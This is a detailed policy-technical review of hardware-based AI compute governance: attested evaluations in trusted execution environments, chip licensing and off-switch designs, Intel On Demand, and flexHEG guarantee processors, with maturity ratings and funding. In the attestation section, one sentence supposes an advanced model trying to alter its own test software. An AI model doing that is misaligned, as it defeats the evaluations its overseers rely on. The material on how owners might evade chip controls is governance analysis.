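Confidential virtual machines suit this plan because they run ordinary software with few changes. They are a type of trusted execution environment (TEE), and companies have a commercial reason to fix many of the problems with TEEs because customers already pay for them. Cryptographic proofs could instead show that a particular model produced an answer, but they make the model several orders of magnitude slower. A chip with one model's weights built into its circuits would tightly restrict what could run on it, but would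 soon be out of date.

The largest gap is that a machine can run more than one virtual machine. An auditor might approve the monitored one while the operator uses another in secret. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, whose operator hides 1% of its capacity:

100 GPUs × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> operations

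This would take about 116 days and reach the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. Auditors could look for hidden work by monitoring power use, testing whether a GPU has the declared model in its memory, or rerunning randomly chosen jobs. Gloria Z says there is still no settled way to combine such checks into a tight limit on undeclared computation.

Attestation at start-up would also miss an attacker who took over the operating system later. Trask and colleagues suggest that a TEE would halt if an advanced model tried to alter its own test software, because the software's fingerprint would no longer match. That would require checks while the model runs, as well as a fingerprint at the start.

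The parties to a treaty would also have to trust the few companies that control the chips' signing keys. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that hardware is hard to audit, and hopes that open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, will make auditing easier. Even with an open design, outsiders can't see much of how a factory makes the chip.

The commercial argument is convincing for the protections customers want. But customers care about the machine that handles their own prompts and have little reason to pay for an account of every other GPU in the building. Gloria Z accepts that companies also gain little from defending against hostile states. Regulators would probably have to pay for or require both that account and those defenses.

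### One evaluation and a whole training run

A single attested evaluation is at about TRL 6 or 7 if both sides trust the cloud operator. The Gemini pilot used real secrets on commercial hardware, but it left out the planned restrictions on hidden code. If the developer owns the machine and might attack it, the rating falls to about TRL 4. The parts work together, but physical attacks have already defeated CPU TEEs of the kind used in both pilots. NIST, the US standards agency, is now working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the research to inform voluntary standards.

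Attesting how a developer trained a model is harder. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* notes that an auditor can't normally confirm which data and code produced a set of weights, because repeating the training doesn't give identical weights. A signed record made during training could link the weights to that data and code.

Mithril's AICert tool makes such records with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component found in many computers. The TPM checks the machine's software and then signs a record that links fingerprints of the training inputs to the finished model. According to Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0*, anyone with the inputs can check that they match the fingerprints. The proof of concept covers only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Mithril Security says that the record proves where a model came from, but that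 people must still judge whether the code and data are trustworthy.

Two later prototypes record more of the process. *Atlas* (2025) uses trusted hardware and public logs to follow a model from training to deployment, and its developers tried it on two example projects. *AIBoMGen* (2026) automatically produces a signed list of a model's ingredients, but a regulator would have to trust whoever runs the training platform.

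With these tools, attested fine-tuning is at about TRL 4. A complete record of a frontier training run would have to combine reports from hundreds of protected environments and account for every restart and replaced machine. Trask and colleagues still list clusters of several protected servers as future work, even for evaluations. Since NASA rates a system by its least mature part, attestation of a whole frontier run is at about TRL 2 or 3.

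A signed evaluation result is useful whatever the developer's other machines are doing. A signed training record can show how the developer made one model, but checking compliance with a limit on total computation also requires evidence that the developer did no undeclared training runs.

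## Chips that need a licence to run

A chip with offline licensing works fully only while it holds a valid signed licence, so an owner who breaks the rules eventually loses full use of it. "Offline" means that the chip doesn't need a constant network connection. Licensing would give a regulator more leverage than Nvidia's location software, which a smuggler can turn off without slowing the GPU, or a TEE, which restricts only the programs that run inside it. Researchers have published several designs since 2024, but nobody has publicly demonstrated one on an AI accelerator.

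### Two proposals from 2024

The idea developed alongside US export controls, because the Commerce Department had asked for technical ways to support them. If a chip stopped working without permission, the government might let companies sell it to customers that the rules would otherwise exclude. Gabriel Kulp, a co-author of O'Gara's report, and others at RAND explored this in a 2024 working paper. O'Gara and colleagues summarise a licensing scheme as having three parts: a licence that grants a certain amount of work, a meter that counts the work, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out.

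In RAND's scheme, the chip slows to 1% of its normal performance, according to Ansari. That would make a single stolen chip almost worthless, but a large stock would still provide useful computing power. In principle, 10,000 chips at 1% perform as many operations as 100 chips at full speed, which is the hidden capacity in Gloria Z's example. A slowdown of this size might be enough to discourage theft but too small for a strict treaty.

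RAND also proposed a limit, called Fixed Set, on which chips an owner can connect at high speed. Each chip would exchange data quickly with an approved group and slowly with all others, so that owners couldn't assemble clusters large enough to train frontier models. One version, from a Commerce Department request for comment, would allow less than 1 gigabyte a second outside the group, compared with the 1,800 gigabytes a second that a B200 can exchange with other GPUs.

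Ansari classes chip-level limits on connection speed as speculative. No chip enforces one, and no published analysis shows what limit would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific computing. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These methods may not keep up with frontier training, but if they do, limiting connection speed will do little to prevent it.

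The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a more general system in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would contain a protected security module. The module would stop the chip from running unless the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The firmware requirement would also force owners to install security fixes.

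CNAS found that AI chips already had some of the necessary parts. But manufacturers don't usually design commercial versions of those parts to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, so CNAS recommended introducing the system in stages. Firmware updates could deliver the first licences, as an extra precaution for exports already planned to places with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident chips would come next, for countries where inspectors could visit occasionally, followed eventually by tamper-proof chips. To persuade companies to add specified security features, the Commerce Department would promise them access to export markets in return.

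### The licence cycle

James Petrie has published the most detailed designs. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, described a way to add licensing to existing chips by updating their firmware. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed building it into the circuits of new chips. The later design works like this:

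1. The chip generates a fresh random number, and the owner sends it to the authority that issues licences.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that grants an allowance and is valid only for that number.
3. The owner gives the licence to the chip, which checks the signature using the authority's public key.
4. If the signature is valid, the chip adds the allowance to a stored total.
5. The total falls by one with each operation. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

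The fresh number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. Petrie uses 128-bit random numbers and calculates that, even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an earlier one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

The chip stops when it receives no new licence from the authority, because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a disconnected chip in an unknown place. A ban therefore takes effect only as existing licences run out. Shorter licences would speed up a ban, but a network failure would then stop lawful users' chips sooner. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, which would leave time to restore the connection or even deliver new licences on a storage device.

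The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. If technicians switched off a licensed machine for repairs, which are frequent in large clusters, its chips would need new licences before they could rejoin the job.

Neither design checks what the chip is computing, so a licensed chip can train any model, including a dangerous one, until its allowance runs out. Petrie suggests future research on licences that work only for particular model weights or approved jobs.

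### A version in firmware

In the 2024 design, a licence is a small file containing a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allowance of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an AI chip.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the count closely tracks how long someone uses the chip. But an idle chip uses up cycles too, so the count doesn't show how much computation went into training a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) builds on this design to propose a worldwide "pause button" on AI development, but would count arithmetic operations instead. Counting operations would make the scheme more useful for enforcing compute thresholds, but it would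 require trustworthy meters, which today's accelerators lack.

The firmware version normally prevents licences from being reused by storing the last licence number and accepting only higher ones, which requires permanent memory that the owner can't alter. Nvidia's documentation implies that the H100 has some, because the chip can block old versions of its firmware, but it is unclear how much is free. Petrie guesses tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence used one bit and 100 were free, a licence would have to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. Less free memory would mean longer licences, which could make it slower to shut chips down. Petrie suggests the chip could instead request fresh authorisation each time it starts, much as in the later design.

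Firmware's main advantage is that it could be installed on chips that companies have already sold. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, but nobody has published one. Owners would also have little reason to install an update that lets someone else turn off their chips. Governments could require the update by law, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty.

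Firmware offers only limited protection against the owner. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the H100's existing security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Petrie accepts this weakness but argues that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. The cheap attacks on processor enclaves are a reason to treat that argument with caution, although they targeted a different part of the server.

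The manufacturer can also undermine the scheme by mistake, since a chip accepts any sufficiently recent firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Nvidia made a similar mistake with a restriction on gaming cards, a feature Petrie describes as more complicated than licensing. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060 with a limit on how fast the card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and within a month it accidentally published a driver that removed the limit.

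### Off-switches across the chip

The 2025 design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each one does a simple but essential job, such as directing data to the left or right, and has its own licence cycle. When its allowance runs out, it stops doing that job and the chip no longer computes correctly. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks while leaving the ordinary circuits beside them intact.

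The main type of block stores only the authority's public key, which the manufacturer builds into the circuit. Because the block contains no secrets, an attacker can't extract a key from one chip and use it to create licences for others. This is an advantage over attestation, which relies on a private key inside the device.

Petrie argues that the blocks would take up very little space. Researchers have already designed a compact circuit for this type of signature that needs fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, and the rest of the block adds little, so Petrie rounds the total to 40,000. The H100 has 80 billion transistors:

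10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

This figure is a share of the chip's transistors, which equals the share of its area only if the blocks are as densely packed as the rest of the chip. It also leaves out the circuits that carry numbers and licences to and from the blocks.

Ansari objects that 40,000 transistors per block looks too few once designers add smartcard-style physical protection, such as circuits that hide secrets from someone measuring the chip's power use or that detect attempts to cause a malfunction. Petrie recommends several such defences but doesn't count them in the estimate.

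The objection is only partly convincing for the main design, whose blocks hold no secrets and so don't need circuits to conceal them. They still need protection against interference that could make a block accept an invalid licence. Ansari doesn't estimate how much larger the blocks would be with this protection, but even if they were five times as large, 10,000 of them would contain only 2.5% of the H100's transistors. Designing and testing the defences may be a bigger problem than the space they need.

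The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret, non-governmental project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It could spend up to $100,000 per chip, which is more than a leading accelerator costs. Petrie still expects the number of blocks to make the attack impractical. The attacker would need to make thousands of precise changes to every chip, and the parts of a modern chip are too small for most circuit-editing tools.

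That argument works only if an attacker has to defeat the blocks one by one. If they all share a design flaw, 10,000 of them offer no extra protection. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several types. One would use a counter in permanent memory instead of random numbers, and would need about 2,000 bits to record daily licences for five years. Another would use secret keys, in case quantum computers eventually break the signatures. A third would compare each licence with a long list of secret bits, without using cryptography. Petrie estimates that after five years of monthly licences, forging one for this third type would still take about a year of guessing. The second and third types put secrets on the chip again, so Ansari's objection applies to them more strongly.

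Every type of block also depends on secrets that the authority holds. For the main type, the secret is the private key that signs licences. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences for those blocks, and if every copy were lost, the chips would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie proposes keeping copies in HSMs in different places, requiring several organisations to approve each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips. The choice of organisations is partly technical, but it is also politically contested.

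Chip owners would worry that a faulty block could stop lawful work or that a hidden backdoor could leak data. Petrie suggests that auditors take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the approved design. Some high-security data centres have no connection to the outside world, and their operators may not want to send out random-looking data that they can't interpret. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of this data per request, but 10,000 blocks with 128-bit numbers would produce 160 kilobytes.

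### What Intel On Demand shows

The closest commercial example is Intel On Demand, which let customers pay to turn on extra features in Intel's server processors. *Intel Software Defined Silicon* (Box, 2022) describes how it worked. The customer installed a key in the processor's permanent memory. The processor then used that key to check an activation file and, if the file was genuine, turned on the feature.

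Intel sold some chip features for a single payment and charged for others by use, as Tom's Hardware explains in *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. The features included SGX and circuits that speed up particular kinds of work. Ansari reports that RAND compared its own licensing scheme to this "commercially viable" product, and O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a licensing system already in use.

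The comparison is now out of date. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that On Demand was available on the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon processors but not on Xeon 6. Intel archived the project's public software on November 10, 2025, according to TechSpot, and removed many of its web pages. Customers had complained about paying to unlock circuits in processors they had already bought. The end of the product shows that buyers may resist this kind of control even when it affects only optional features, though it doesn't suggest that the technology failed.

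On Demand also had a much easier threat model. A customer without a licence still had a working processor and could manage without the extra feature or buy a different model. Most customers were businesses that depended on Intel for support and could face legal action for cheating. If a few had unlocked features without paying, Intel would have lost some revenue. A licence for an AI chip would control the whole machine, and the people most determined to evade it might be smugglers or governments beyond the reach of legal action. One successful evasion on a large cluster could defeat the purpose of the rule.

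A one-time purchase is also technically simpler because the processor checks the licence only once, whereas an AI chip would have to keep an accurate count for years while its owner had ample opportunity to interfere. On Demand shows that a manufacturer can sell processors with licensed features, but its commercial record provides little evidence about whether the licensing could withstand a hostile owner.

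### What exists and what Congress may require

Most of the parts of a licensing scheme exist in some form, but the complete AI schemes exist only on paper:

| Scheme | Effect of having no licence | What exists publicly |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, offline licensing | Chip slows to 1% of its performance | Usage counters and secure boot on current chips, but no complete scheme |
| RAND, Fixed Set | Chip has fast connections only within an approved group, whether or not it is licensed | Fast connections between GPUs, but no enforced limit |
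| CNAS, security module | Chip does not operate | Some of the parts on current chips |
| Petrie, firmware | Chip stops | Secure boot and protection against old firmware on the H100, but no licensing firmware |
| Petrie, security blocks | Essential circuits stop | Separate designs for the signature and random-number circuits, but no prototype or simulation of a block |
| Intel On Demand | Extra feature stays off | A commercial product, now apparently discontinued |

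Ansari places hardware off-switches at TRL 2 to 3. The security blocks belong at the lower end, since the case for them rests on calculations. Licensing through firmware is closer to TRL 3 because its main parts already work in commercial chips. However, nobody has shown them working together as a licensing system. O'Gara and colleagues say researchers still need to study how owners might defeat the slowdown on current chips, and how to manage licences for hundreds of thousands of chips at once.

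Representative Foster wants to make licences compulsory, though these questions remain unanswered. In 2025 Reuters reported that he was planning a bill to track chips and to stop them from starting up unless they were properly licensed under the export rules. The Chip Security Act covers only the tracking.

In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would propose stricter legislation in the new year. According to Newsroom America, the legislation would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect. Foster had not published the text by early December. If the check happened only when a chip connected, the law would require less than the RAND and Petrie designs, in which permission expires unless the owner renews it.

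Foster's account of Nvidia's private assurances was about location tracking, so it isn't evidence that the company considers licensing feasible. Licensing needs a mechanism that can stop the chip from running, while a chip only has to answer a message for its location to be checked. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that manufacturers would first have to build licensing into future chips, and would probably do so only if a law or treaty required it.

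## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG)

A licence can stop a chip from running, but it does not restrict what the chip computes while the licence lasts. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the most ambitious hardware proposal and would do both. It would seal an AI accelerator in an enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which would monitor the accelerator and check its use against agreed rules. If a government promised not to train any model above a certain size, it could use its chips to prove to a rival that it had kept the promise, or to block any training run that would break it, without revealing how it builds its models.

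A neutral inspector could do the same job by seeing everything and reporting only whether each side had complied. But in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) think it would be extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers would trust that much, so they want the hardware to take the inspector's place.

The concept came from David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, of the British government research agency ARIA. In August 2024, a short memo outlined it and an interim report gave the first full design. ARIA then commissioned a three-part series, published in June 2025. The first part is an overview, the second is Petrie and Aarne's engineering report, and the third, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers agreements between states.

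### Two demands

The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) lists two requirements that together distinguish flexHEG from other proposals. First, there must be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even through highly sophisticated tampering, unless the attempt permanently disables the chip. Second, decision-makers must be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

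The second demand comes from uncertainty about which rules governments will want. RAND's Fixed Set would build one rule into a chip, whereas a guarantee processor could run any checking program that the authorised parties approved. Such a program might limit the computation or data used in a training run, require safety tests during large runs, or encrypt a finished model so that only approved flexHEG chips could run it.

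In *flexHEG*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Davidad divides control of the chip between its owner and a governing authority. The owner should be able to trust that nobody can secretly use the mechanism to read or alter their data, regardless of later updates. The authority should be able to trust that it can block forbidden computations, even if a foreign government secretly helps the owner. Cutting the device open should disable the chip and reveal no data.

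Funders soon relaxed the first demand. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) states that a design need not make physical attacks by states impossible, only too expensive to repeat across the tens of thousands of chips in a frontier training run. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* (2025) goes further. It concludes that states willing to break rules openly probably can't be stopped from tampering, and focuses on adversaries who fear detection.

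The designers also became more cautious. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) wrote in their interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, that it was unclear whether a state could break the best existing enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought a state probably could, although they found the cost per device hard to estimate. No published design therefore meets the first demand against a state, and the proposal's value depends on how much it can raise the cost of an attack.

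### The guarantee processor and what it can see

The guarantee processor can be much less powerful than the accelerator because it only needs to check samples of the accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne suggest it should be able to repeat the calculations of one of the 192 main processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. It would also need a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, and circuits for encryption and signatures.

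A small, simple processor is easier to audit than a whole accelerator, and its designers could publish the plans without revealing an accelerator maker's trade secrets. Auditors could then scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the plans. Another option is to put three processors from different manufacturers in each device and act on the answer that at least two give. Petrie and Aarne warn that this might make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the accelerator.

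Two open designs could provide a starting point. OpenTitan, which Google and its partners launched in 2019, is a root of trust that checks a device's firmware and protects its keys. Google announced in February 2025 that the manufacturer Nuvoton had begun making production chips. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced in 2022, has a similar function and is built into a larger data-centre chip. Its second version, announced in 2024, added signatures designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

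Both projects are much more mature than flexHEG, but neither design monitors what an accelerator computes. Petrie and colleagues propose extending them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing a suitable open processor block would take 10 to 40 person-years.

The processor can only enforce rules about things it can observe. Petrie and Aarne consider five sources of information:

| Source | What it could show | Main difficulty |
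|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The model's structure and the state of the work | A sophisticated owner may be able to falsify readings taken from outside the chip |
| Instructions | Which operations the accelerator has been told to perform | The accelerator must carry them out faithfully |
| Network traffic | How chips divide up a job | It reveals little about work that stays inside one chip |
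| Performance counters | Numbers of operations and memory accesses | The accelerator itself produces the figures |
| Power use | The general type of work | It gives only indirect evidence of the calculation |

An owner would find it harder to falsify several sources consistently than just one. Software could look for patterns in these sources, but it would sometimes misclassify lawful work, and a determined owner could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passed. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend that ambitious research focus on a stricter method, in which the developer's software declares each operation as it happens. The guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the declared calculations, compares the results and adds the operations to a log. Another program then checks whether the log as a whole complies with the rules.

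The log could grow too large for each device to keep a full copy. Petrie and Aarne assume that an accelerator runs 10 kernels a second (a kernel is a small program that the chip runs as one unit of work) and that each kernel takes a kilobyte to describe. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would add a gigabyte to the log every second, so the devices would have to divide up the checking.

Their figure of 10 kernels a second may also be far too low. In Asad and Grunseid's test of a small language model, the CPU sent the GPU about 185 pieces of work in each 4.5-millisecond step, or roughly 41,000 a second. The difference may be smaller for large training jobs, which use bigger kernels, but the estimate needs testing on real jobs before anyone can judge whether the method would work.

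### Two places to put the check

In the interim report's design, every accelerator has its own guarantee processor between it and the outside world. All data and instructions pass through a component called an interlock, which the guarantee processor can read and control. The interlock can block a forbidden job without damaging the chip. It can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so the interlock's designers need to know less about the accelerator's private workings.

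The disadvantage is that the interlock must keep up with the chip's data traffic. An H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of this traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power. If the interlock sat between the chip and its memory, encrypting the traffic there would take about 11%. Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce this overhead.

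The other version reuses the network card, which connects a server's accelerators to the rest of the cluster. Petrie and Aarne consider it the most promising component for outsiders to modify. Modern cards contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and can handle about 100 gigabytes a second. Data-centre companies can replace them without redesigning the accelerator. Amazon already uses its own cards to keep customers' virtual machines separate.

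But a network card can monitor less than a full interlock. The 72 GPUs in an Nvidia NVL72 rack exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the cards that connect the rack to the wider cluster. If a model is small enough to train inside one rack, little of its training traffic might therefore pass through those cards. The cards could read the accelerators' memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne think a sophisticated owner might falsify these readings.

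A separate component is also easier to leave out. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge in the interim report that a smuggler who obtained accelerators before anyone fitted the guarantee processor would have unrestricted chips. If manufacturers cooperated, they could prevent this by making each accelerator work only with its own guarantee processor.

Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator would give better security and better access to data, but it would take longer. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs. Older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier work, so flexHEG chips would replace them at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers started. A modified network card or a firmware update might be ready in two to four years if it proved easy to fit into existing systems.

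The series aims for deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. Only the versions that are faster to develop, which are also less secure, had any chance of meeting that date.

### Sealing and disabling the chip

The enclosure has to protect the accelerator and its memory as well as the guarantee processor, to stop anyone from feeding the processor false information. Heat, cables and repairs make this much harder than enclosing a bank's security module. O'Gara and colleagues still listed robust protection against tampering as an open challenge in May 2025.

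A larger enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. It could surround a server, a rack or, in the extreme case, a whole building. But an attacker who opened it would gain access to many accelerators at once, and it would contain more parts that might fail. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that technicians don't have to open the enclosure after every fault.

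To cool the chip, a sealed liquid circuit could pass heat to a second circuit at the enclosure wall, or the heat could pass through solid metal. The interim report calculates that a 700-watt chip behind two centimetres of copper would run about 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure, but newer chips produce more heat.

The enclosure's response to an intruder depends on its purpose. If an agreement only requires evidence about past work, seals and cameras may be enough, provided inspectors visit. Petrie and Aarne think a team could adapt existing methods to data centres within one to three years, though they note that attackers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals. If the hardware must enforce rules on future work, the chip has to destroy itself before an attacker can disable the guarantee processor. One proposal is to build thousands or millions of microscopic fuses into the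 accelerator, which would require a new chip design. Other proposals would damage the chip with a surge of electricity or a heat-producing material.

A chip that can destroy itself creates new risks. In the interim design, the chip disables itself if the sensors' battery fails, and a false alarm could destroy a working accelerator instead of only erasing its keys. A hostile state might also try to trigger the mechanism in a rival's data centres. Petrie and colleagues would therefore keep the tamper sensors completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could set them off remotely.

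### Linking chips and changing the rules

A frontier training run uses thousands of accelerators, so the guarantee processors must be able to recognise each other and protect the data that they exchange. Petrie and Aarne describe the following procedure:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of the devices it will send to. They come either from an outside authority that approves the connections or from a list stored on the device.
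3. Each processor creates a fresh secret key for its outgoing data and sends it, encrypted, to the approved recipients.
4. The recipients use that key to decrypt the data and check that nobody has altered it.

If an outside authority supplies the public keys, it learns the layout of every cluster before work begins and can refuse to approve one that is too large. With a stored list, the authority learns nothing but has less control. In both cases, a sender uses the same secret key for all its recipients because AI jobs often send the same data to many chips. An attacker who compromises one device could therefore use its keys to expose or falsify traffic from every device that sends data to it.

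The same processors need a secure way to receive new rules. Under the published scheme, they accept an update only if enough of the authorised parties have signed it. If seven governments shared control, for example, an update might need five signatures. A small change, such as adjusting a threshold within an agreed range, could require fewer signatures than a new program. An update could also change which parties are authorised to sign.

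If the chips only report on their work, updates can be voluntary, because each report shows which rules the chip checked. But an owner of chips that enforce rules could ignore a stricter update. Petrie and Aarne would prevent this with expiring licences that specify the oldest permitted version of the rules. With three-month licences, an owner could delay a change by up to three months. Davidad wants updates as often as every ten minutes so that governments can respond to an AI emergency. The chips could receive them through a one-way link that lets no data out.

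Frequent renewals would also give the signatories more power, since the chips would stop working if the signatories withheld approval. One safeguard is a permanent set of basic rules that a chip can fall back on, perhaps at reduced speed. But if someone found a security flaw in the fallback version, the authorities couldn't fix it without the owners' cooperation. Petrie and Aarne also see no simple way to choose the fallback's limits, because generous limits would weaken the agreement and strict ones would offer owners little protection.

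### Counting computation across several chips

The most detailed example in the series is a method for counting the operations used to train a model across many chips. Ordinary records might not reveal a false declaration, such as a developer claiming that 80% of a data centre was serving users and 20% was training models when all of it was training one model.

In the method that Petrie and Aarne sketch, each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every device whose work could have influenced the data it holds:

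1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory. The interlock gives itself a new identity and sets its count to zero.
2. The interlock's own count rises as its accelerator works.
3. Whenever it sends data to another device, it attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new devices to its own log. If a device is already there, it keeps the higher of the two figures.

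The entries in a log add up to the operations that could have contributed to the result. Petrie and Aarne give an example in which one accelerator, here called A, performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back:

| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
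| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

Both logs now add up to the correct total of 3,000. If each device kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries prevent this double counting and take up little space. A log covering a million devices would be about 30 megabytes.

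Data from outside the cluster are harder to handle because a developer could partly train a model, export it and bring it back labelled as ordinary training data, which would hide the earlier work. An auditor could examine and approve incoming data, or the system could delay the use of new data. Petrie and Aarne consider a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run and a three-month delay. They say that reaching 10<sup>27</sup> would take at least 30 months because it would require linking ten runs. But ten runs need only nine delays between them, or 27 months, plus the time for the runs themselves. Small amounts of data could enter without delay, but the system would record them so that they didn't add up to a large amount unnoticed.

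The method also assumes that each interlock has an accurate count for its own accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting the count from performance counters, the program code or power use. But users can reset today's counters, and power use gives only an approximate count. The example therefore leaves open how to obtain trustworthy counts to add up.

Even with accurate counts, the total only approximates the computation used for training. It can be too low because it leaves out work whose results never leave a chip, such as failed attempts to generate artificial training examples. It can be too high if an accelerator does two unrelated jobs without a restart, because the log counts the work on both toward the accelerator's next output. A regulator could allow for these errors when setting a threshold, but would first need measurements from real training runs, which Petrie and Aarne do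 not report.

### What teams have built

The memo colour-codes the readiness of flexHEG's parts on a scale from TRL 2 to TRL 6. The aim was to bring them all to at least TRL 7, and the memo predicted "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. In its call for applications, the Survival and Flourishing Fund similarly expected parts to start at TRL 2 to 4 and wanted them at TRL 6 or 7, with prototypes within 12 months. Since NASA rates a system by its least mature element, a complete flexHEG would have started at about TRL 2.

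Work on a first proof of concept had begun by August 2024. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues describe it as an open-source system made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. It was a starting point for other researchers, not meant to satisfy all the security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned an existing prototype that monitored an accelerator through detailed measurements of its power use.

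The largest known round of funding came at the end of 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants worth $4.1 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson:

| Recipient | Recommended amount |
|---|---|
| Earendil, for two projects on security layers and standards | $1,342,000 |
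| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila and the Center for AI Safety | $51,000 |

According to a grant record on Longterm Wiki, Tallinn gave another $500,000 in 2024 for the company Saturn Data to work on prototypes.

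These sums are small for the task. Petrie and Aarne expect a working system to cost an outside group $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four main projects total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the results. Longview Philanthropy considered giving $2 million to $10 million to start a dedicated organisation that would build working flexHEGs within two to three years. Even if it had started when the call closed in June 2025, it would not have finished before mid-2027.

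Public evidence of progress is limited to individual components. TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, which jonathan h described in a recruitment notice as protection against model theft and the disabling of on-chip governance mechanisms. At the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025), researchers presented tests of a way to destroy a GPU when sensors detect tampering, though they did not present it as part of flexHEG. A team listed in the technology directory PL Network reports demonstrating prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. None of these accounts describes a guarantee processor checking a real training job inside a secure enclosure.

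No full flexHEG prototype appears to be public as of early December 2026, almost a year after the memo's target date. In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, which develops a way to gather evidence from a cluster's data traffic, still classed tamper-proof enclosures and memory-monitoring chips as proposed solutions. The think tank IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls for a publicly backed research programme to develop the same combination of enclosure and guarantee processor. Some teams may have made progress in private, but outsiders can't test the security of hardware they haven't seen.

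### How the proposal changed

The original vision for flexHEG was stricter about privacy than most proposals for governing AI chips. Each chip would enforce the agreed rules by itself, send nothing to any authority and reject any update that weakened the owner's privacy. According to the memo, this would remove any need for registries, location checks or human inspections.

By 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Davidad, had concluded that important parts of this vision were probably infeasible, at least at first. They are confident that some version of flexHEG can work, but early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules. The first systems might depend on locks, seals and cameras. Inspectors would probably have to visit, because nobody could reasonably trust a new mechanism to be flawless before it had been widely used. The inspectors would need to know who owned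 the chips and where they were, which would require the kind of registry that the memo hoped to avoid.

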